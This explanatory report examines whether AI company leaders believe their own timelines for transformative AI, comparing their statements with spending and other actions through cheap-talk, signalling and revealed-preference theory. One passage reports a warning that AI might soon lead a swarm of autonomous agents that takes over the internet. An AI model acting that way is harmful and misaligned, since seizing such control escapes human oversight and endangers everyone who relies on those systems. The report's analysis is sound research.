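# Do AI leaders believe their own timelines? Comparing what they say about transformative AI with what they do

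## What do AI leaders say about timing, and why might their words and actions differ?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI systems that amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Dwarkesh Patel said Amodei expected this in one to three years and asked why Anthropic was not ordering far more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Amodei disputed that his forecast meant Anthropic should order far more compute, but he did not dispute the one-to-three-year timeline.

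He is one of several heads of AI companies who say that something of this kind is close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, notes that some leaders of frontier laboratories expect human-level AI within one to four years. Investors, governments and employees have to decide how much weight to give such statements, and observers disagree about whether the speakers mean them. One way to find out is to compare the statements with how much leaders spend, what contracts they sign, whom they hire and where they keep their own money. The comparison is evidence only about what leaders expect, since a sincere forecast can still be wrong.

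### The terms

Speakers use several terms for what they are predicting, with different meanings. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but speakers disagree about the exact threshold. Sarma and colleagues require AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is close to the wording in the founding charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Others use a lower threshold, or at least think that AI has already met it. Many chief executives have suggested that AGI is here, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an article from December 2026. Two leaders may therefore agree completely about what current systems can do, even if one says AGI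 is here and the other says it is three years away.

*Powerful AI* is Anthropic's own term. In a submission to the US government, Anthropic (2025) listed four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- use of every interface open to a person who does digital work;
- autonomous work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks;
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

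The "country of geniuses" is shorthand for the same thing. This standard requires much greater intellectual ability than most definitions of AGI do, but a system could meet it before the economy changed at all.

A *timeline* is a person's set of probabilities for when a given level of AI will arrive, though people often reduce it to one date. A *stated expectation* is what the person says about the timeline, in public or in private. A *revealed expectation* is the timeline that would best explain what the person does. Patel inferred one from Amodei's reasoning about compute, telling him it would suit someone who thinks the world is ten years from AI that generates trillions of dollars of value. Amodei replied, "That's just not my view."

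### Three dates that people confuse

Part of that disagreement is about which event the date refers to. An AI capability can exist in a laboratory, earn large revenue some time later, and change the economy later still. Sarma and colleagues make much the same distinction between capability, deployment and societal transformation. The *diffusion lag* is the time between when a capability first exists and when it has a commercial or economic effect.

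Amodei keeps the dates apart when pressed. He told Patel that in the slowest case he still finds plausible, the country of geniuses exists in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions in 2030. Even his slow case therefore puts only two years between the first date and the second. For the third date, he offered a growth rate. He thinks AI may lift economic growth to 10 or 20 per cent a year, which is far above anything on record for a large rich economy but far below the threefold yearly growth in the industry's compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a separate estimate for medicine, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

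Patel was suspicious of the lag itself and said people cite diffusion to excuse what the models cannot yet do. He argued that taking on AI workers should be easier than hiring people, because an AI system can read a company's whole message archive in minutes and a firm can copy a system it has already vetted. Firms already hire people all the time, at a cost of more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is as easy for a developer to install at a large company as at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. He also cited Anthropic's revenue, which grew roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, as evidence that diffusion is fast but not instant. I don't think either man's evidence settles how long the lag will be for systems much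 stronger than today's.

In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Some of that 69-year gap must come from how the survey's designers phrased the questions, because changes of framing alone moved answers by ten to fifteen years. Even so, most of the people whose job is to build AI have no single answer to when it will arrive.

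### Anthropic's prediction for late 2026 or early 2027

The best-documented forecast from any of these companies' own papers is also one whose earliest date is near. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its advice for a national AI Action Plan. In the introduction, it stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On the next page, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

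Anthropic stated the forecast more firmly in its web announcement of the same submission, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited the forecast to Amodei's (2024) essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about the good that powerful AI might do.

These are three different forecasts. "Could emerge as soon as" gives the earliest date the speaker thinks possible, and someone can say it while believing the most likely date is years later. "We expect" gives the most likely date, and that window closes around March 2027. The sentence about the administration gives a deadline. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to a forecast first has to choose which of the three to use.

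Amodei has since continued to describe powerful AI as near but has been less specific about the date. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". A few weeks later, in the interview with Patel, he put the slow end of the plausible range at 2028. In June, Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the observed pattern that more compute yields more capable models, hold for "only a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028, which is later than the window in the web announcement but well within the administration's term.

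By September he thought progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, and he called on the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own) that takes over the entire internet, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He also wrote of gaining "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". At the end of November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

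At the start of December 2026, the prediction was still open. Parts of the definition look close to being met. Amodei wrote in June that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. The Nobel standard is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for it, so a company could about as easily declare it met as unmet. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, an October article from CBS News, said AI was not yet capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic's four properties do not include this ability, although a "country of geniuses" would probably have it.

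I think the web announcement was probably too early by some months, and perhaps by more than a year, but the January 2029 deadline remains well within reach. Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin of error is respectable, but it is several times wider than the window his company announced.

If companies slow down on purpose, a late arrival of transformative AI would also be weaker evidence of what they expected in 2025. In a post that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first, broad stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

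### Statements by other leaders

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's call in September. Altman wrote on X that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Neither gave a date. Their agreement suggests that they also think something dangerous is near, but it is about as consistent with expecting it in five years as in one.

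Their remarks on jobs concern the third date, when the economy changes. In May 2026 Altman said that he had expected AI to affect entry-level white-collar jobs more by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong about this", according to The Post Millennial's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that useless people could be pacified*. He was correcting a forecast about employment, which he could have done without changing his date for AGI. Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2025 that AI would take over digital jobs "like lightning", which describes how fast the change would happen but not when it would start.

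| When | Speaker and audience | Claim | What would arrive | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the US government | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027"; "during this Administration" | Powerful AI (four properties) | None given |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the public | "late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI (four properties) | None; "we expect" |
| 2025 | Musk, to Rogan's listeners, in The Post Millennial | AI takes over digital jobs "like lightning" | Job replacement | None given |
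| Early 2026 | Amodei, to Patel | Within ten years; 2028 in a slow but plausible case | "Country of geniuses" | 90% for ten years |
| Early 2026 | Amodei, to Patel | Before 2030 | Trillions of dollars in revenue | None; "hard for me to see" otherwise |
| May 2026 | Altman, in public remarks, in The Post Millennial | Less effect so far than he had expected | Loss of entry-level office jobs | None given |
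| June 2026 | Amodei, in an essay on policy | One to two more years, if scaling laws hold | Powerful AI | "Likely" |
| September 2026 | Amodei, to the public, in Financial Express | Six to twelve months | AI able to lead a swarm that takes over the internet | None; "could" |
| September 2026 | Altman and Musk, on X, in Financial Express | Agreement that AI should slow down; no date | No threshold named | None given |
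| November 2026 | Amodei, in an essay on legislation | AI is passing people "in domain after domain" | No threshold named | None given |

### What a single date hides

Only one row of the table has a number in its last column. This is a serious gap because two people can name the same date but expect very different things.

Suppose that two forecasters, asked at the end of 2026 when transformative AI will arrive, both answer "2030". Each is giving a median of four years, meaning that they think arrival within four years is as likely as not. The first thinks the chance is the same every year, about 16 per cent for each year that begins without the breakthrough, so her probability of arrival within two years is 1 − 0.5^(2/4), or 29 per cent. The second thinks arrival depends on a build-out with a fairly predictable schedule. His probabilities form a bell curve centred on year four with a standard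 deviation of one year, so his probability of arrival within two years is about 2 per cent.

These two forecasts have very different implications for someone who must decide today on a data centre that takes two years to build. The first forecaster also leaves a 25 per cent chance that nothing arrives for eight years, which the second all but rules out. She has more reason than he does both to hurry and to hedge.

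Amodei's figure of 90 per cent within ten years has the same problem. If the yearly chance is constant, it implies a median of three years and a 37 per cent chance within two. The figure fits a narrow curve centred on year eight equally well, though his other remarks strongly suggest the earlier timing.

### Four possible explanations of a mismatch

A leader's words and actions might differ for four broad reasons, and more than one can apply to the same person.

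- The leader is insincere, and privately expects a later date than the public one, or an earlier one. Fundraising and lobbying can both reward a slanted date.
- The leader is uncertain, and acts on the whole spread of dates. Amodei defended his compute orders in this way: a company that buys for 2027 and gets its geniuses in 2028 goes bankrupt.
- The leader would like to do more and cannot. Data centres take a year or two to build, and Amodei told Patel that the world could not produce $10 trillion of compute for the middle of 2027 whatever anyone was willing to sign.
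- The leader and the observer mean different things by the same words. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of the lines of code within three to six months, and he says that this came true at Anthropic and some other places. Many people had heard him say that 90 per cent of software engineers would no longer be needed. In his account several stages lie between the two, among them AI that writes all of the code and AI that does every task in an engineer's present job, and even then engineers may move to higher-level work. An observer who took the second meaning and then saw Anthropic hire engineers would find a contradiction that Amodei's actual claim does not contain.

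## When does a public statement tell us what a leader believes?

A leader who gains from a biased forecast may still be telling the truth, so listeners must judge how much of the forecast to believe. Economists study this problem as *cheap talk*, meaning statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can enforce or check at the time. They have found that a biased speaker can convey some information, though usually much less than the statement seems to contain.

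### How much a biased speaker can convey

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows the truth makes a statement, and a receiver who does not know it then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how near transformative AI is, with 1 the nearest. A chief executive knows the number. An investor, who starts out thinking every value is equally likely, listens to the chief executive and then estimates it. The investor wants the estimate to equal the true number, but the chief executive wants it to be higher by an amount b, and the investor knows this. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the investor's estimate and the estimate that person wants.

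If b is 0.1, meaning the chief executive wants the investor to believe a number 0.1 above the truth, complete candour cannot last. If the investor took every number at face value, a chief executive who knew the truth was 0.3 would have a reason to say 0.4. If the investor subtracted 0.1 from whatever he heard, the chief executive would say 0.5 instead, and any larger discount would lead him to exaggerate more.

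Vaguer statements can be credible. Suppose the chief executive can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". An investor who believes her will estimate 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above", the middle of each range. If she knows the truth is 0.25, she wants an estimate of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she honestly says "below". If the truth is 0.35, she wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she honestly says "above". If it is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so either message suits her equally. She never has a reason to lie, so the investor can believe both messages.

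A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the general cut-off, 1/2 − 2b. With more messages, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. A third message is therefore impossible when b is 0.1, because the second range would have to be more than 0.4 wide and the third more than 0.8. Three messages are possible if the bias is halved to 0.05. At a bias of 0.25 the cut-off reaches zero, and from that point the chief executive's statements cannot convey anything. These are upper limits on communication, because there is always another equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores her (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*).

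This means that a chief executive's forecast is less informative than its precise date suggests. Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" is a window of a few months, but an investor who suspects even a moderate bias should read it as something closer to "fairly soon". A statement that progress is slow deserves more weight, because a speaker who wants to sound optimistic has less reason to make that claim falsely. In the example, the "below" message narrows the truth to a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the "above" message.

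A biased speaker's comparisons can also be credible when her overall claims are not. Chakraborty and Harbaugh study experts with strong biases, such as lobbyists, stock analysts and salespeople. Wolitzky works through one of their examples, in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. Nobody would believe her if she praised both, but she can truthfully say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a leader who wants investors excited about everything might be believed when he says that AI will automate programming before laboratory work. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because they require a seller who does not care at all which good she sells. A leader whose company earns its money from programming tools does not meet that condition.

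The model greatly simplifies by assuming that the listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias, and that the two interact only once. The assumption about direction matters most here, because a chief executive's bias depends on who is listening. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel in which misreporting is penalised. This is closer to the position of a company that gives interviews and also files documents under legal liability.

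### Six audiences at once

A leader who speaks in public cannot give investors one date and regulators another. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that this constraint can make a statement either more or less credible. Suppose transformative AI is either "near" or "far", and the leader would like investors to believe "near" and regulators to believe "far". The invented numbers below show what the leader gains when each audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

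| The truth | From investors | From regulators | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Far | −2 | +3 | +1 |

In private, neither audience can believe him, because he would tell investors "near" even when the truth is far, and regulators "far" even when the truth is near. In public, both totals are positive, so he has no reason to lie. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It depends on the balance between the two audiences. If regulators mattered only a third as much, the total for "far" would fall to −1, and he would always say "near" in public, whatever he believed.

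Adding an audience can also prevent communication that would have worked without it, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. In their example, a firm could speak honestly to investors but also wants to frighten off a potential competitor. If deterring the competitor matters more to the firm, investors learn nothing from its public statements. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) shows, in a richer model, that a speaker who could inform both audiences privately can always inform them publicly.

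Speakers sometimes do best by saying nothing definite. If investors already act as though AI is near and regulators act as though it is far, the leader in the table gets a payoff of 3 from silence whatever the truth is, compared with 2 or 1 from an honest statement. Altman and Musk named no date when they endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, which is equally consistent with this motive and with not knowing the date.

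Real leaders face at least six audiences. The directions of influence in this table follow from what each audience can give or withhold, and nobody has measured how strong the influence is.

| Audience | Usual temptation | Why | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Nearer | Early arrival justifies a high price and heavy spending now | A missed date hurts at the next funding round |
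| Recruits | Nearer | People want to join before the decisive work is over | Some candidates fear the technology or expect it to end their careers |
| Regulators | Farther | A distant danger gives less reason for rules today | Urgency helps a company that wants subsidies, power plants or limits on foreign rivals |
| Customers | Mixed | Urgency persuades firms to adopt AI | Buyers may wait if a far better product is a year away |
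| Rivals | Mixed | A confident date may discourage new entrants | It may also provoke established rivals to spend more |
| The public | Farther | Talk of imminent job losses and danger causes a backlash | Dramatic claims attract attention and users |

Several of these incentives favour understatement, and some leaders of large technology companies have behaved accordingly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world.

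The table also complicates the rule that pessimism is more credible. In May 2026, Altman said that AI had affected entry-level office jobs less than he expected. Investors might have taken this as an admission against his interest, but it would have been good news to people worried about jobs, whose goodwill he needs.

### Statements and acts that cost something

If words alone are weak evidence of a belief, a leader can do something that would not be worthwhile for a person who did not hold it. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market is the classic example. Employers cannot see who is able, and everybody claims to be. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by 3 units, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing 2 units for an able student and 5 for a less able one. Only able students will enrol, so employers can identify them by their degrees even if they learn nothing useful.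 This works because the degree takes more effort for less able students. If the effort were equivalent to 2 units for both groups, everyone would enrol and employers could not tell them apart.

James Fearon, a political scientist, brought the idea to relations between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished leaders who *sink costs*, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, from leaders who *tie their hands* by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, extended this to four mechanisms in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and applied them to AI:

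- *Tying hands* means making a commitment that is costly to break, such as a public promise to test AI models.
- *Sunk costs* are due at the outset whatever happens later, as with a large investment in facilities for testing AI.
- *Installment costs* continue into the future. CSET gives the example of tools that account for how data centres use their AI chips. It also puts in this class Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product.
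- *Reducible costs* fall due up front, but the signaller can recover them over time. A company that invests in models whose workings people can interpret may get its money back later.

CSET studied how governments and companies can reveal their intentions. Most of its examples would be poor evidence about timelines. A testing laboratory, for instance, costs a leader the same whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2045. Spence's condition requires an act that a leader who expects AGI in 2045 would regret.

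Even an expensive act can fail this condition if it also brings an advantage. Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money but also improves the chance of winning a war. In his model, bluffing is possible when mobilisation has both effects, but not when a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. Data centres similarly cost money but also serve ordinary customers.

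Holding back a finished product is closer to a pure cost. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because the model was too good at attacking computer systems. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that selected technology partners got access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Ball's *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* explains that AI companies recover much of the cost of training a model in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so each lost week matters. Ball was writing about government limits, but a company that delays by choice gives up the same weeks of sales.

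Anthropic sacrificed less than it seems, however. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, notes that the supposedly dangerous model went to forty companies and then leaked. Calling a product too powerful to sell is also a good way to advertise the company's next one. The decision is evidence of what Anthropic believed about a model it had already built, and that relates only indirectly to when it expects powerful AI.

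If powerful AI makes the world vastly richer, a penalty for breaking a commitment that seems huge today may seem trivial afterwards, and so may not deter anyone. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*. With forecasts, it is less of a problem when the predicted date is too early than when it is too late. A leader who wrongly says "two years" will face the consequences in a world that AI has not transformed, where money and reputation still matter as usual, while one who wrongly says "thirty years" might face them when nobody cares. Patell and Guest also warn that the people in charge may change, or change their minds, so a sacrifice a company made in 2023 is weak evidence of what it expects in 2026.

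### The charge that AGI talk is marketing

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, makes the most thorough case against taking these forecasts seriously. It argues that AI companies constantly assert that AGI is close and have made the claim "central to their sales pitch for investment". It says the claim has a "market-boosting function" because, as long as AGI seems close, investors keep paying for the chips and data centres that the largest companies need, and current products get credit for abilities that only a future system would have. Warnings of catastrophe help too, it argues, because they portray the technology as immensely powerful.

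The companies also choose what counts as AGI, so their leaders can avoid ever being clearly wrong about its date. OpenAI, for example, reportedly defined AGI in an agreement with Microsoft as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made the charge more bluntly in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). He said businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". In his view, warnings of danger let a company present itself as the only safe owner of the technology, which leaves everyone else dependent on that company.

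This is a serious argument in cheap-talk terms. Leaders gain a lot by exaggerating, listeners cannot check their claims, and missing a predicted date has so far done leaders little harm. A leader who expects AGI in 2045 might therefore say much the same things as one who expects it in 2028. If so, their statements should barely change anyone's estimate of what they believe.

Some of the supporting evidence bears on whether the leaders are right rather than whether they believe what they say. Both the AI Now Institute and Barfield cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That would be a reason to think the leaders mistaken, but it does not show that they privately agree with the majority. The AI Now Institute's historical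 example has the same limitation. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI and did not deliver them, but its backers could have sincerely believed those promises.

### Three replies to the charge

People who think the leaders are sincere point out that some of them held similar views before there was much money in doing so. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He is unlikely to have invented this belief to promote a company that did not yet exist.

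Altman's 2015 post is good evidence that he took AI seriously at the time. It is weaker evidence of when he expected transformative AI to arrive, because someone can think AI is the greatest threat to humanity and also think it is forty years away. He also had some stake in the subject, since he was about to help found an AI laboratory. Even if he was sincere in 2015, a speaker can keep repeating a view as a sales pitch after he has stopped believing it.

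Another reply is that these warnings invite regulation, which companies usually dislike and which can be expensive. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Department of Commerce banned people who are not US nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over security concerns. The next day Anthropic suspended access for every user. The government relaxed the ban on 26 June and lifted it a few days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Ball points out that companies build data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. A ban like this therefore threatens the core of their business.

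Treating the ban as a loss Anthropic accepted in order to be honest has two problems. First, Anthropic's warnings may not have been the ban's only cause. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* credits Mythos with a major shift in federal policy, including an executive order of 2 June on screening models before release, but adds that the shift followed a public clash over the military use of Claude. Officials may have used safety rules to discipline an uncooperative company. Second, Anthropic may not have expected the ban, in which case the ban is no evidence of what the company was willing to lose by speaking honestly.

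Amodei's later actions are more informative. In September, knowing what an alarmed government could do to his sales, he publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. Kersting could answer that rules that slow everyone protect the leading companies. Still, someone who only wanted to sell a product would probably have become quieter after June. This is fairly good evidence that Amodei believes the danger is real and not far off, though it doesn't show whether he expects it in two years or six.

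The last reply is that people with nothing to sell agree. Barfield names two prominent academics who also warn about powerful AI: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Their agreement shows that people can hold such views without having a product to sell. It is much weaker evidence for the leaders' dates, because someone can fear powerful AI without expecting it within one to three years, and two famous academics are not a representative sample of the field. Employers' interests also do not fully determine what people say. In early 2025, Yann LeCun told AFP that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, even though he was Meta's chief AI scientist and had as much reason as anyone to promote its products.

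The marketing theory can also explain Nadella's dismissal of AGI, even though Microsoft stood to gain enormously from excitement about AI. Microsoft had other large businesses to protect from regulators and could fund itself, so it had less need to promote AGI than a young company that had to raise billions every year. But if the theory can explain both men's statements, it no longer predicts very much.

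### Honest people with a biased view

Leaders may also be sincere but systematically too optimistic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that the gap between academics and companies may reflect how people choose careers. Someone who thinks present techniques are very powerful is more likely to join a company that is putting a lot of resources into them.

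The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 researchers have estimates that form a bell curve centred on 15 years, with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the 50 with the shortest estimates go to work at AI companies, their average estimate will be less than 5 years, even if they all report their estimates honestly. Investors may then narrow the group further by funding the founders with the boldest plans.

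People may also come to believe claims that benefit them financially. A founder who spends every week persuading investors and recruits that AGI is close hears the case for it far more often than the case against. This is plausible but hard to show for any particular leader, because people make the same statements whether their belief is motivated or ordinary conviction. One sign would be that a leader's belief grew stronger as their stake in it grew. Altman's 2015 post is slight evidence against this explanation in his case, at least for his belief that the technology matters.

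An investor can follow cheap-talk theory and discount a forecast for the speaker's wish to mislead, but this does not correct either kind of sincere bias. Comparing words with deeds also fails to expose the error, because a sincere optimist spends, hires and invests as if the forecast were right. The comparison can only identify a leader who says one thing and expects another. Because this report is about what leaders expect, a sincerely biased leader counts as believing the timeline.

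### Consistency across audiences and years

A leader who gives investors one date and regulators another, in the same week and for the same level of AI, has adjusted at least one of the dates to suit the audience. Anthropic's forecast from March 2025 is a small example, since the company gave the public a firmer version than it gave the government. The difference might be salesmanship, or a press officer might have shortened a sentence without noticing that the meaning changed.

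Matching statements are harder to interpret, because a sincere person and a careful liar who knows that recordings leak would both repeat the same date to everyone. Private remarks are stronger evidence of belief if the speaker did not expect them to become public and had no reason to impress the listener. Remarks to investors in a closed meeting do not meet the second condition.

Repetition over the years can also mislead. A leader who says "two years away" every year is moving the predicted date a year later each time. Between March 2025 and June 2026, the middle of Amodei's window moved from about the start of 2027 to about the end of 2027, a slip of roughly one year in fifteen months, although the June statement depended on scaling laws continuing to hold. An honest forecaster can produce the same receding dates that critics complain about. The earlier forecaster, who gives a constant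 yearly chance of 16 per cent, will truthfully answer "around four years" each time. But she should lower the 16 per cent after enough years without a result, and a leader who never does so is either not updating or not reporting the update.

A change of message does not prove that a leader is insincere. In 2015, Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. Shortly before his brief removal as chief executive in November 2023, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, does not mention extinction. The change could have come from seeing how AI systems actually behaved over those nine years, or from having to deal with investors, customers and regulators who would rather not hear about extinction.

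## Can a belief be worked out from a choice?

If a leader's words leave several explanations open, their actions may rule some out. But a choice depends on both how likely the person thinks an outcome is and how much they would value it, and an observer can see neither. To learn what a leader expects, an observer has to know or assume something about what the leader wants. This complicates the view, which *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes as common among economists, that one should believe only what people do, not what they say.

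### From purchases to probabilities

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to build a theory of consumers from what they buy, without referring to utility, which is hard to observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists now say that she has *revealed a preference* for the basket she bought. Samuelson added a test of consistency, which is that she should not buy the rejected basket on another day if she can still afford the one she chose before. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how later economists extended this to test whether a person's purchases fit any stable set of preferences.

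The method assumes that shoppers know what they are buying. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer unaware of her mistake would conclude that she likes eating wasabi that way, and would predict her next meal badly.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how a person's beliefs and preferences might both be worked out from her choices. His theorem applies to anyone whose choices among bets meet certain consistency conditions. For example, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows should also rather win $1 if it rains than if it snows. A person who meets all the conditions behaves as if she gave every event a probability and every outcome a utility (a number measuring its value), and always chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average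 utility.

An observer could estimate a leader's probability that AGI will arrive by 2030 by offering her a choice between $100 if AGI arrives by then and a lottery ticket that pays $100 if it wins. The observer varies the ticket's chance of winning until she is indifferent between the two. If she is indifferent when the chance is 30 per cent, her probability appears to be 30 per cent. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains that this approach is appealing because it finds the beliefs a person is ready to act on.

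### One choice, many explanations

Real choices are rarely simple bets, and people with different motives and beliefs can make the same one. Manski's example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, say $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski worked out what six kinds of proposer would offer, each with one of two motives and one of three beliefs about the responder.

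| The proposer's belief about the responder | Offer if he wants only his own money | Offer if he cares equally about both players |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 50% chance of accepting nothing, and will certainly accept half | $2.50 | $5 |
| Will refuse nothing, and will certainly accept half | $5 | $5 |
| Will refuse nothing, and is certain to accept only the whole $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types of proposer offer $5, so an observer who sees that offer cannot tell a generous proposer from a selfish one who fears refusal. The other two types make unusual offers that would identify them, but only because the example allows just six types.

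The same difficulty arises when a leader spends heavily on AI. He might be nearly sure that transformative AI is close and expect a moderate profit from it, or he might think it unlikely but expect the winner to make a vast fortune. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that the notion of revealed preference is so unclear that economists should abandon it.

### When money changes its value

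A deeper problem with Savage's method is that a dollar may be worth more to someone in one future than in another, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. In one of Baccelli's examples, an expert on a country's politics believes that one candidate will win the election, and that his victory would be such a disaster that she would no longer care about money. She therefore won't bet anything on him, and anyone who took her bets as a forecast would conclude that he has no chance.

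Smaller differences also distort the result. Baccelli imagines a man who believes his wife has a one in two chance of surviving an operation. If she dies, he will enjoy everything he buys half as much, so he bets as though her chance of survival were two in three.

This matters a great deal for transformative AI, which could change the value of money more than almost any other event. Suppose a leader thinks transformative AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. If he expects it to make nearly everything cheap, a dollar might be worth a tenth as much to him if it arrives as if it doesn't, and he would bet as though the chance were only 9 per cent. If he expects wages to collapse, so that only people who own capital have an income, a dollar might be worth ten times as much, and he would bet as though the chance were 91 per cent. So a leader who seems to act as though AI is far off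 may in fact expect it soon, but think he won't need the money when it comes.

More observations of the same kind would not solve the problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) shows that an observer can replace a person's beliefs with any other beliefs that give every possibility some chance, adjust the utilities to compensate, and fit the same choices. Savage admitted in a letter that the problem was serious, but he was willing to accept it until somebody found a better method. The usual workaround is to assume that money is worth the same whatever happens.

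Even that assumption depends on the unit of account. The paper *State-Dependent Utilities* illustrates this with two currencies. If their exchange rate differs between two futures, at least one of them must be worth more in one future than in the other. Suppose an hour on an AI chip will sell for $3 if transformative AI arrives and $1 if it does not. A leader who is indifferent between winning $3 only if AI arrives and winning $3 only if it does not is also indifferent between winning one chip-hour in the first case and three in the second. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the leader in both cases infers that the leader gives AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving, while one who assumes this of a chip-hour infers 75 per cent.

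An investor who only wants to predict whether a company will order more chips can use any pair of beliefs and utilities that fits its past orders. But a regulator who wants to use the leader's judgement as evidence about AI needs to know what the leader actually believes.

Tsakas proposes a way to work out a person's belief from their choices. In his example, a man is paralysed, and his wife is indifferent to buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. He then joins a drug trial with a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he received, so her bets on which it was should be reliable.

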